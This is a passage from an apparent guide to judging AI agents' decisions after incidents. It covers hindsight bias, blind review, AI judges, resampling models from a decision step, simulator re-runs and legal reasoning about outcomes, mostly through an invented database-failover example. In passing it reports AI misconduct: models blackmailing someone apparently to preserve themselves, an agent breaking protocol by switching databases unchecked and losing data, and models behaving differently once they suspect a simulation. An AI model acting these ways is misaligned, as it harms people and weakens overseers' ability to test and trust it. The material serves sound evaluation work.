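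Both models are now old. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer ones for hindsight bias, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In one session, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, Jhang told it that the outcome had happened, then asked it to set that aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave slightly lower estimates in the second case, the opposite of hindsight bias. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher.

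This is better than the 2023 results for older models. But Jhang's situations were short, nobody in them was to blame, and the models may have seen the published items in training. Overcorrecting is also an error, though a smaller one.

Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one helps. In people, averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy. In the models, the effect depended on the model and the task. Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, covering several biases, and 11 gave a result that held up. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b learned that something had happened and then had to say how probable it was, the five-estimate format moved its answers 10.7 points further from the correct 100%. Sonnet's answers to the same question improved by 4.2 points.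 A company considering this format should test it on its own judge first.

### Measuring the bias that remains

A company can measure how much endings sway its reviewers by giving matched groups the same record with opposite endings. Suppose it randomly assigns 60 reviewers to three groups and asks them to rate the failover in which the agent did check the backup first, using the scale from −3 to 3. The figures are invented.

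| Ending | Reviewers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| The backup was current, and no data were lost | 20 | −0.1 |
| None | 20 | −0.4 |
| The backup was out of date, and data were lost | 20 | −1.4 |

All the groups rated the same decision, so the gap of 1.3 points between the first and last groups estimates the bias. Compared with the group that saw no ending, a bad ending lowered the rating by 1.0 and a good ending raised it by 0.3. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect size d is 1.3 / 1.2, or about 1.1. The standard error of the gap is 1.2 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.38, so the true gap is probably between about 0.5 and 2.1.

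Detecting a small gap takes many more ratings. The company would need about 90 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point. It can run an AI judge that many times in fresh sessions, but repeated runs of one judge on one record are weak evidence about other records or other judges. A team of six people can instead rate a few dozen records, with each person seeing each record only once, half with good endings and half with bad ones. Since some of the endings are false, the company should use practice cases and tell the reviewers afterwards.

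### Telling good decisions from bad ones

Reviewers could pass the opposite-endings test by giving every decision the same rating, so they also need to tell sound decisions from unsound ones. The usual measure, the share of faulty runs they catch, can be badly misleading.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled refund requests correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, into copies of those runs. This produced 400 runs with known correct labels, 100 clean and 300 faulty. In 125 of the faulty runs, the fault led to a wrong refund or a missed escalation. In the other 175, the outcome was still right.

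An AI judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome, 45% of the silent ones, and 33% of the clean runs. The first two figures therefore overstate how well it could spot faults, especially silent ones, which it flagged only 12 percentage points more often than clean runs.

Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags. A judge that catches every fault and raises no false alarms scores 1, and one that can't tell the two apart scores 0. Measured this way, the judge scored +0.393 on the faults that broke the outcome and +0.048 on the silent ones. (These are not 84% and 45% minus 33%, because the false-alarm rate varied with the type of request, and not every clean original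 was in the judged set.)

Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but only because it would have flagged the clean run too. A smaller judge flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults even though it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

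When the larger judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the faults in those four types and flagged none of the clean runs. It still missed most false promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. The experiment covers one simulated desk and two small models, so the percentages won't carry over to other judges, although the need for clean comparisons does.

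In the matching record for the failover, the agent would face the same full disk but slow the incoming writes. If reviewers condemn the unchecked switch in 18 of 20 readings and the slowed writes in 12 of 20, they catch 90% of the bad decisions but also condemn 60% of the good ones, so their discrimination is only 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. They are probably reacting more to the emergency than to the agent's response.

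### What blinding costs

The compiler can easily remove too much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how well AI judges do without the material that an answer had to respect, such as the document it was meant to summarise. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Without the document, the most expensive judge did hardly any better than the cheapest, though it cost at least ten times as much.

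Acting on such verdicts can make answers worse. In another experiment, two small models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%. A reviewer of the failover who hasn't read the protocol is in a similar position. The compiler should withhold the outcome and whatever reveals it, but include everything else the agent had.

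Reviewers also shouldn't receive a reference answer when several answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries the original article, and it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a good summary written by a person, it flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. After an incident, engineers often write down what the agent should have done. A reviewer who reads that note before rating the decision may penalize any other reasonable choice.

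A shorter record can work nearly as well as a full one. A judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source found almost as many errors as one that saw all of it, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms, which is a good reason to make reviewers cite log entries. But if the person shortening the record knows the outcome, they may select the wrong entries.

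Reviewers who don't know the outcome will miss some harms. For example, switching databases might have cut off a second service that nobody knew relied on the old one. The record of what happened afterward also shows whether the agent reported the switch honestly and tried to limit the damage. Someone must examine that record too, but as a separate task with its own verdict. If the damage reveals a risk that the agent could have discovered beforehand, the compiler can add the missing evidence to the first file and send it to new reviewers.

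### When everyone already knows

After a large failure, everyone at the company may know the outcome by the next morning. The company can still ask an outside reviewer who doesn't know the outcome to rate the decision, or use a fresh session of an AI judge that can't search the web and whose training data predate the incident. If the case has been in the news, changing the names and dates helps, but readers may still recognise an unusual case.

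If no blind reviewer is available, the company can combine the remedies that did best in experiments. It should warn the reviewers before they open the file, give them odds estimated by someone who doesn't know the ending, and show them a version with the opposite ending beside the real one. Each reviewer should write down what they already knew. The report should acknowledge that these steps don't make the review blind.

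The opposite-endings test then indicates how much to trust the result. If bad news lowers this team's ratings by about one point on similar cases, a −1 for the failover might have been a 0 from someone who hadn't heard about the lost data. The company should treat a rating that close to 0 as undecided, and hold off on penalising or retraining the model because of it. Adding the point back wouldn't reliably correct the rating, because the bias varies from case to case.

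## Re-running the decision to see what else could have happened

A blind reviewer works only from the record, but investigators can sometimes also stage the situation again to see what someone else does in it, or what the same agent does on another try. People who criticise a decision usually have an alternative in mind, and a re-run can test whether that alternative was realistic. The test is only fair if whoever takes the agent's place has the same information the agent had and no more time.

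### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed the Airbus on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five with serious injuries.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator to find out whether the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 could have reached a runway. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reports 15 usable runs. In eight of them, the pilot turned towards an airport at once and landed safely. Five of seven attempts at one LaGuardia runway succeeded, as did two of six at another and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey.

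Those pilots had a full briefing. The real crew had to notice what had happened, work out how much thrust was left and decide where to go. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for this, then headed for the LaGuardia runway with the highest success rate in the simulations, and the landing failed.

A single attempt is weak evidence, since a manoeuvre that works half the time can easily fail once by chance. But a plane without thrust keeps losing height, so any delay makes turning back harder, and nearly half the attempts failed even without one. The captain also said that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. The direct route crossed Manhattan, so taking it would have put people on the ground at risk. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

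The NTSB judged the crew's departures from procedure by what the crew could have known. The airline's checklist for losing both engines ran to three pages and assumed a failure above 20,000 feet. The crew got through about a third of it. The NTSB did not blame them for not finishing, since this was the most suitable checklist they had, and recommended requiring manufacturers to write one for low altitudes. The captain had also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, long before the checklist called for it. If he had followed the printed order, the crew would never have reached that step. The investigators praised the result, but a better reason to approve of his decision is that the step was quick and ruled out no other option.

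The checklist also called for a flap setting of 3 before landing on water, but the captain stayed at 2. Setting 3 would have let the plane fly more slowly. The investigators still found his choice reasonable, given his experience and the limited guidance available. They were less satisfied with his airspeed, which was lower than he thought and contributed to a hard touchdown, but they noted that other alarms had suppressed the low-speed warning and attributed part of the difficulty to stress and workload.

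Like the briefed pilots, an engineer who re-enacts the failover the next morning knows about the problem in advance, and will query the out-of-date backup straight away. A fair test would use someone who hasn't heard about the lost data, and give them the same log, the same unanswered call and a disk that is filling up at the same rate.

### The attentive driver

Road-safety researchers often use a computer model of a driver as the substitute. Nobody can accidentally tell it about the crash beforehand, and researchers can run it through the same crash as often as they like. They also have to specify exactly how well it drives, which sets the standard for any driver they compare with it.

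Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software in Waymo's driverless cars with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who keeps both eyes on the conflict. From reconstructions of ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, they took 16 conflicts in which one driver had to react to another's dangerous move, and simulated the software and the model in that driver's place. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model 10. They estimated that the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model 84%. The software's lead of two collisions is small, and both comparisons depend on Waymo's own simulations.

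The comparison is still more demanding than the one it replaced. Scanlon and colleagues explained when they first circulated this work in 2022 that their previous study had compared the software with the drivers who had actually crashed. Police had recorded many of those drivers as impaired, so doing better than them proves little. NIEON represents a driver who is always attentive, which no real driver is.

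Some regulators use a simpler model with a fixed reaction time. Scanlon and colleagues object that people react faster when a danger grows faster. They add that it is often unclear whether to start measuring the reaction time when a car edges over the line or when it is plainly not going back.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) describe what appears to be the same design in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver judges another car by how quickly it grows in view, and cannot detect changes too slight for a human eye. It expects others to follow the rules until their movements suggest otherwise. Surprise accumulates as events depart from what the driver prefers, and when the total reaches a threshold, the driver abandons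 its plan and picks the best of a limited number of new ones. It also takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals. The team tuned the model on two kinds of conflict, tested it with the same settings on a third, and reported a close match with human drivers.

Such a comparison can leave out earlier choices that led to the emergency, as a crash in January 2026 showed. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the driverless-car safety expert Philip Koopman replies that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another road, and would never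 have needed an emergency stop.

Both can be right, because they begin the comparison at different moments. In the Chandler study, NIEON starts with the car's own speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, so it measures only how well a driver reacts from there. If Waymo used it the same way for the Santa Monica crash, the hypothetical human driver also arrived at 17 mph. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, but doesn't yet give a cause. ReD can also represent drivers who slow down before a conflict begins, so researchers could use it to test Koopman's objection.

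A re-run of the failover that starts at the disk alarm has the same blind spot.

### Resampling a language model

Engineers can return a language model to the moment of a decision with no memory of the incident that followed, which is impossible with a human pilot. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. Resampling means restarting the model many times from a chosen step of the trajectory to see how often it acts the same way.

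1. Choose the step, usually the one just before the decision point. Load the context the model had there, with the same model version, tools and settings.
2. Restart the model from that step many times, each time in a fresh session.
3. Sort the continuations into categories written down beforehand. An AI judge can do most of this if a person checks its work.
4. Change one piece of evidence in the context, restart the model as many times again, and compare the rates.

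Suppose the agent switched without checking the backup, after the harness had dropped the warning about slow copying from its summary. The reviewers restart the model 60 times from the original context and 60 times with the warning put back. These counts are invented.

| Next action | Original context | Warning put back |
|---|---|---|
| Switch without checking | 21 | 9 |
| Check the backup | 9 | 18 |
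| Slow incoming writes | 24 | 27 |
| Wait and keep calling | 6 | 6 |

The lost warning seems to explain part of the behaviour. The company should repair the summaries, but that won't be enough, because the model still switches blindly in 9 of 60 restarts that include the warning.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, also compares single decisions, because re-running a whole task is expensive and later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The table stops at the next action for the same reasons, and because doing so avoids having to simulate the database.

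Resampling can also test whether a stated reason made any difference. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and restarted the model 100 times from every sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan had more effect. A reviewer who read only the log would probably have concluded that self-preservation was the motive.

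Reviewers should be wary of writing new reasoning for the model. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they stopped the blackmail entirely. If a reviewer adds "I should check the backup first" to the reasoning and nothing changes, the reason may be that the sentence didn't fit what the model would have written. Editing a tool result or an instruction is usually a cleaner test, provided the new text looks like something the system could have produced.

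### How often, how bad, and compared with what

The 21 blind switches in 60 restarts show how often this model acts this way in this context. They don't show how dangerous the act is or whether another option would have turned out better, and each of those questions needs a different experiment.

To find out how often an unchecked switch ends badly, the reviewers hold the action fixed and vary the facts that the agent couldn't know. In the failover case, the backup should be out of date in 30% of the re-runs, because that is how often it would be out of date on similar nights. If the reviewers instead restore the company's systems exactly as they were that night, the backup is always out of date, so every switch loses data and the act looks certain to fail. Past records may give the 30% figure without any simulation.

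An exact copy can show what a different action would have achieved. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed and kept failing when restarted. Another model read each failed run and proposed a different action at one step. The program then restored the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times for each run.

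The agent might have recovered anyway on a second try, so Canale and Soulis also reran it five times from the same step with its original action. They call this the placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the placebo. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five with the placebo, the score is 60 percentage points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points, though its lead over the others could have been due to chance.

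These models had the benefit of hindsight because they knew the run had failed. In a second test, a supervising model watched runs unfold without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing runs afterwards but the worst of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live than afterwards on the same runs. The live supervisors had fewer places to intervene, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. Still, finding a repair in a finished log is weak evidence that the agent should have seen it at the time.

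Here is how the answers would look for the unchecked switch.

| Question | What stays fixed | What varies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this model do it? | The context | The model's random choices | 21 of 60 restarts |
| How often does it end badly? | The action | Facts the agent couldn't know | 30% of such nights |
| What would slowing the writes have yielded? | The situation and the odds | The action | An expected loss of 30 instead of 120 |

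Confusing how often a model makes a decision with how sound the decision is, or with whether it causes harm, leads to bad verdicts. Switching blindly is just as poor a decision for a model that does it in 1% of restarts as for one that does it every time, and even the model that does it every time may go months without losing any data.

### What the counts can support

A rate from a few dozen restarts is only an estimate. For 21 blind switches in 60, the usual 95% interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60), or roughly 23% to 47%. Restoring the warning lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 5 to 35 points. The warning probably matters, but 60 restarts are too few to tell whether its effect is small or large.

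The formula fails when the harmful action never occurs, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the company changes the instructions and sees no blind switches in 60 restarts. If the true rate were still 5%, the chance of 60 clean restarts would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but quite possible. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. For 60 restarts, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. To lower it to 1%, the company needs about 300 clean restarts, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

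If a thousand of these agents each met a full disk once, a true rate of 5% would mean around 50 blind switches.

All 60 restarts also come from one step on one night. A thousand more would give a precise rate for that night but wouldn't show what happens on other nights. To learn how the model handles full disks in general, the reviewers should restart from many records and expect the rate to vary between them.

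Reviewers should also decide in advance which edits to try. If they try 20 edits that make no real difference, about one will appear to matter at the usual 5% level, and a reviewer who reports only that one is reporting a result due to chance. If the AI judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless continuations as blind switches, it will flag about six in 300 clean restarts, so a person should read every continuation it flags and a sample of the rest.

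The count should include only the restarts, not the original incident. The reviewers are studying this night because the agent switched, so adding that switch would inflate the rate.

### Would a comparable operator have done the same?

The British psychologist James Reason popularised just culture's substitution test in the 1990s. If a colleague with similar training and the same information would probably have done the same, punishing the individual won't prevent the next accident, and the reviewer should look for the cause in the equipment, procedures or training.

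The investigators of flight 1549 came close to running this test. The certification rules for landing on water assumed a very shallow approach, about half a degree below the horizontal. In 12 usable simulator runs, only one pilot achieved this, an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The other 11 runs ended at angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and the captain had come down at 3.4. Other pilots, fully briefed and in no danger, did about as well as he had, which suggests that the rules were based on an approach that crews can't normally fly.

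An AI agent's decision can be re-run by replaying the record with other models. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of one of its 2026 incidents, and two newer Claude models took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model. If other models nearly always avoid the action, the original model needs attention, but if they all take it too, the instructions or tools are more likely to be the cause.

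An action can be common and still be wrong. The standard for a deviation is what a competent operator would have done, and most operators may fall short of that on a difficult shift. Road researchers also set a standard above common practice when they compare cars with a hypothetical driver more attentive than any real one. Models also resemble one another because their developers train them on much the same text, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

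In the back-office study, for example, Canale and Soulis collected 62 failures, 5 of which none of the 13 models could repair. A scripted solver completed every task the program generated, so a correct course of action existed from the start. The models may have failed partly because each was allowed only one replacement action, which can be too little to save a run that has already gone wrong. Still, it would be odd to conclude from their shared failure that the original agents had done nothing wrong.

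The comparison also has a practical weakness, because a second model that starts in the middle of the record has to continue another model's reasoning. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, sentences taken from other models had small and unreliable effects, so the second model may not treat the earlier reasoning as its own. Reviewers can avoid this by leaving out the reasoning and giving the model only the instructions, messages and tool results. They can also start it from the beginning of the task, but then it may never reach the same decision.

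### When the re-run isn't the same situation

To follow an agent beyond its next action, engineers need something to answer its tool calls. They can use a restored copy of the real system or have another language model invent the replies, as Anthropic did for its longer re-runs. Invented replies can differ subtly from real ones. In the failover, they can also determine the result, because whoever writes the backup's reply chooses whether the backup reports a problem.

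A restored copy can diverge from the original run without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored files were identical to the saved ones, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state all agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the divergence.

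The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved it, all 24 matched. The final grade was the same in every run, so checking only the end result would also have missed the fault. Their runs did not use a model, and it is unclear how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour. Reviewers should still compare at least one unedited re-run with the original log. Canale and Soulis go further and replay every earlier action to confirm that each reply is identical before they change anything.

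The record of what the agent has already done can also affect the re-run. When a model is restarted just before the switch, its context may include an hour of its own writing about why a switch is needed, and Anthropic warns that restarted models may carry on with misconduct already in the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that put the same false claim in different parts of a record. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it came from a user or a tool than when it appeared among their own thoughts.

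Deleting a fact from the context doesn't fully undo its influence either. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint and had the model continue from portions of that reasoning. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. A reviewer who removes a misleading message from the failover log should therefore restart the run from the point where the message arrived, before the agent had reasoned from it.

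Restarting the agent from several points shows how committed it already was to the switch at each one. If the rate of blind switches is 5% from the disk alarm and 80% from a step ten minutes later, what happened in those ten minutes is worth examining. Early restarts reflect more of the model's general tendency, while late ones reflect more of the situation its earlier steps had created.

A model may also notice that it is in a re-run. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say what they would do on a real system. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may act more recklessly, and one that suspects a test may behave better, so reviewers can't assume that re-runs are biased in one direction.

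Reviewers can make the re-run more convincing by keeping the original text intact, using real tools on an isolated copy of the system, and checking that their edits match the style of the log. They should also count how many continuations include the model mentioning that it may be in a test. If the model switches databases in 20 restarts and calls the situation a simulation in 18 of them, the reviewers have measured what it does when it thinks the database is fake.

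## How much weight the outcome may carry

Hiding the outcome from reviewers keeps it from distorting their verdict, but it also deprives them of evidence, because a bad result can sometimes help them understand how the agent made its decision.

Baron and Hershey showed that people give outcomes too much weight, but they accept two uses of them. An outcome can be a clue to what the decision maker knew or did, which is most useful when the decision maker has a motive to hide the facts. It can also improve probability estimates for later decisions, unless the odds were already known for certain, as they are with an ordinary deck of cards.

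### Bad results as evidence

The fullest argument for using outcomes is in Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*. It starts from the fact that bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. If three quarters of 100 good decisions turn out well and three quarters of 100 bad decisions turn out badly, then 75 of the 100 bad results come from bad decisions. Someone who knows only that one of these decisions turned out badly should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it was a bad one from 50% to 75%.

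The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the result follows a bad decision divided by how often it follows a good one. Here the ratio is 75/25, or 3. If it were 1, the result would not be evidence either way.

Wittlin applies this to *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988). A police officer had shot and killed a driver, and said that the man had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. A jury that heard the driver was unarmed awarded more than $1.6 million, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jury should know only what the officer had known. A dissenting judge replied that the absence of a weapon was evidence of how the driver had moved, and so of whether the officer's account was true. Wittlin agrees with the dissent, and points out that courts have admitted the same kind of evidence for over a century in homicide trials where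 the defendant claims self-defence.

The missing weapon could help the jury decide what the driver did, but not what an officer may do when a suspect reaches quickly into his coat. Wittlin illustrates that limit with a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. Whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent, because no fact about the decision is in doubt.

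*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) breaks the inference from an accident into two steps. An accident makes it more likely that the true risk was high. If the defendant was in a position to know the true risk, as the maker of a product often is, the accident also makes it more likely that the defendant knew it was high. But the outcome is only indirect evidence of what the defendant knew, so it adds nothing if the reviewer can establish that another way.

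### The failover with a gap in the log

Suppose the log has a gap just before the switch, so the reviewer can't see whether the agent checked the backup. Based on the rest of the record, the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that it did. Switching loses data 5% of the time after a check and 30% without one. In 1,000 such cases, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Data lost | Data intact | Total |
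|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checked | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| The agent did not check | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The agent had skipped the check in 60 of the 100 cases with data loss, so learning of a loss raises the probability that the agent skipped the check from 20% to 60%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The probability that the agent skips the check and loses data is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, the probability that it checks and still loses data is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60%.

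A good result is much weaker evidence about how careful the agent was, because most switches turn out well with or without a check. The agent had skipped the check in 140 of the 900 cases without a loss, or about 16%, which is only slightly below the original 20%.

If the log shows that the agent made the check, the loss doesn't change the chance that the agent skipped it, which was already zero.

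The gap may also be smaller. Suppose the log shows that the agent queried the backup but doesn't show the reply, and there is a 10% chance that the agent misread the reply. The risk of data loss is still 30% if the agent misread it and 5% if it didn't. The probability of a misreading followed by a loss is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, and that of a correct reading followed by a loss is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so a loss raises the chance that the agent misread the reply from 10% to 40%.

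Reviewers can use the outcome to revise their view of what the agent knew or did before the decision, if the record leaves that unclear. They shouldn't use it to change how they rate a decision whose facts they already know.

Even where the record has a gap, reviewers should look for better evidence before giving weight to the outcome. Wittlin explains that the value of a piece of evidence depends on what else is available, so a witness who says the red car ran the stop sign adds little if there is a video. The backup may keep its own log of the queries it receives, and one line in it could settle a question that the loss alone leaves reviewers 60% sure about.

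### The kind of loss

The size of a loss can be evidence too. Wittlin compares three advisers who recommended "safe" investments that lost 2%, 40% and 99% of their value respectively. Competent advisers often recommend investments that lose a little, but hardly ever one that loses everything.

The kind of harm can matter more than its severity. A sponge left in a patient's abdomen is better evidence of malpractice than a fatal heart attack after surgery, because careful surgeons almost never leave sponges behind, but their patients do sometimes have heart attacks. The legal doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from an accident like the sponge without knowing exactly what the defendant did. The doctrine arose when injured people could not obtain a defendant's records, and it pressured defendants to produce them. Customers whose data an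 AI agent has lost are in a similar position if only the company has the agent's log.

In the failover, the reviewer should find out how old the backup was. A check can easily miss a backup that is a few seconds behind, but it would rarely miss one that stopped copying last week. Suppose the backup turns out to be more than a day old in 10% of switches where the agent skipped the check and 0.1% of switches where it didn't. Finding such a backup multiplies the odds that the agent skipped the check by 100, raising the probability from 20% to 96%.

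### Counting the loss twice

The result depends on the starting figure of 80%. A reviewer who knows about the loss may see the gap in the log and put the chance of a check at only 50%. Applying the likelihood ratio of 6 to those even odds then counts the loss twice and gives an 86% chance that the agent didn't check. The starting figure should come from someone who doesn't know the outcome, or from a record of all this agent's switches. Past incident reports are not a suitable source if every one of them was prompted by a loss.

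Some legal scholars, including Judge Richard Posner, think a fair juror in a civil case should start from even odds. Wittlin objects that this ignores what people know about how common wrongdoing is. In the failover, starting from even odds would also produce the 86%.

Psychologists have disagreed about inferring a decision's quality from its outcome. In 1992, Hershey and Baron argued that an outcome is a valid though imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism of earlier research rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that because carelessness causes losses, a loss must come from carelessness. A reviewer who considers only the 60 losses that happened without a check commits this fallacy, which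 the failover calculation avoids by including the 40 losses that followed a check.

Sanchirico accepts that people may add an irrational adjustment to the rational one but suspects that experiments have overstated it. For example, the students in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment could reasonably have assumed that the city knew more than they did about debris under its own drawbridge. A similar doubt applies to Baron and Hershey's heart case, but not to their roulette bets, where nobody could have had private information. Kneer and Skoczeń also tested the effect in several ways and concluded that it was a systematic distortion. Rational inference probably explains some but not all of the shift in people's judgements after a bad result.

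### Who bears the mistakes

In *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, Pelled (2023) concludes that those who judge the facts should ignore outcomes in most cases, even if they are perfectly rational. Using outcomes skews their view of people's conduct, which distorts the incentive to follow the rules.

In the 100 failovers with data loss, reviewers who ignore the outcome and go by what is most likely will assume that every agent checked and be wrong 60 times, while reviewers who use the outcome will assume that no agent checked and be wrong 40 times. Using the outcome leads to fewer mistakes, but each one wrongly blames an agent that did check.

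Pelled makes one exception when the outcome could count for or against the defendant, and another when people would otherwise have too little reason to comply. Both can apply to agents. If a company also reviews switches that ended well, the outcome sometimes helps the agent, though only slightly. And reviewers who ignore losses will never catch an agent that skips its checks if nobody logs them. Logging the checks would solve this without blaming careful agents.

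### When losses repeat

Even with a complete log, a reviewer can be unsure how likely the outcome was. Hedden's *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* discusses a juror who must judge how likely a train was to derail on a dangerous stretch of track. The juror may have all the evidence and still misjudge how likely it makes a derailment. If a train did derail, the juror's estimate is more likely to have been too low than too high, so it is rational for the juror to raise the estimate.

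The argument is sound, but one event usually justifies only a small change in the estimated risk. If the 5% estimate came from 20 losses in 400 earlier switches made after a check, one more loss raises it to 21 in 401, or 5.2%. If it was a rough guess, and the true risk was equally likely to be 2% or 8%, one loss raises it to 6.8%. Both figures are still below 7.5%, the risk at which switching and slowing the writes have the same expected loss.

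Repeated losses can show that the 5% estimate was wrong. If it were right, the chance of four or more losses in the next 20 checked switches would be less than 2%. If that many occur, the company should suspect that the check misses a common fault. At a true risk of 20%, switching after a check has an expected loss of 80, compared with 30 for slowing the writes. Agents should then stop relying on that check to justify switching, but the earlier switches were bad decisions only if the agents who made them could have known about the losses.

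### Moral luck

Some philosophers think a worse result can deserve more blame even when every fact about the decision is known. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised the problem in two 1976 essays, both called "Moral Luck". Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to get his brakes checked. The driver is to blame for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, but he has only been a little careless if no child appears. Philosophers now call luck in how one's actions turn out "resultant luck". Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, but they also believe that the driver who kills a child deserves more blame than the one who doesn't. Nagel thought this conflict was real and did not claim to resolve it.

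Williams considers a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams also argues that some choices can be justified only by their results. His example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art and can justify this to himself only if he succeeds. Williams accepted that even success might not justify the painter to the people he had hurt. An agent that breaks protocol has to justify its choice to other people, so a successful gamble may not excuse it.

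Those who reject resultant luck say that the two careless drivers deserve equal blame. They think people put more blame on the driver who killed a child partly because the death makes them suspect worse driving. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman takes a middle position, that the drivers are equally blameworthy but the one who killed the child is to blame for more things. Ordinary opinion seems to favour treating the unlucky person somewhat differently. Kneer and Skoczeń's readers wanted to punish the unlucky farmer more even when they thought both farmers had run about the same risk.

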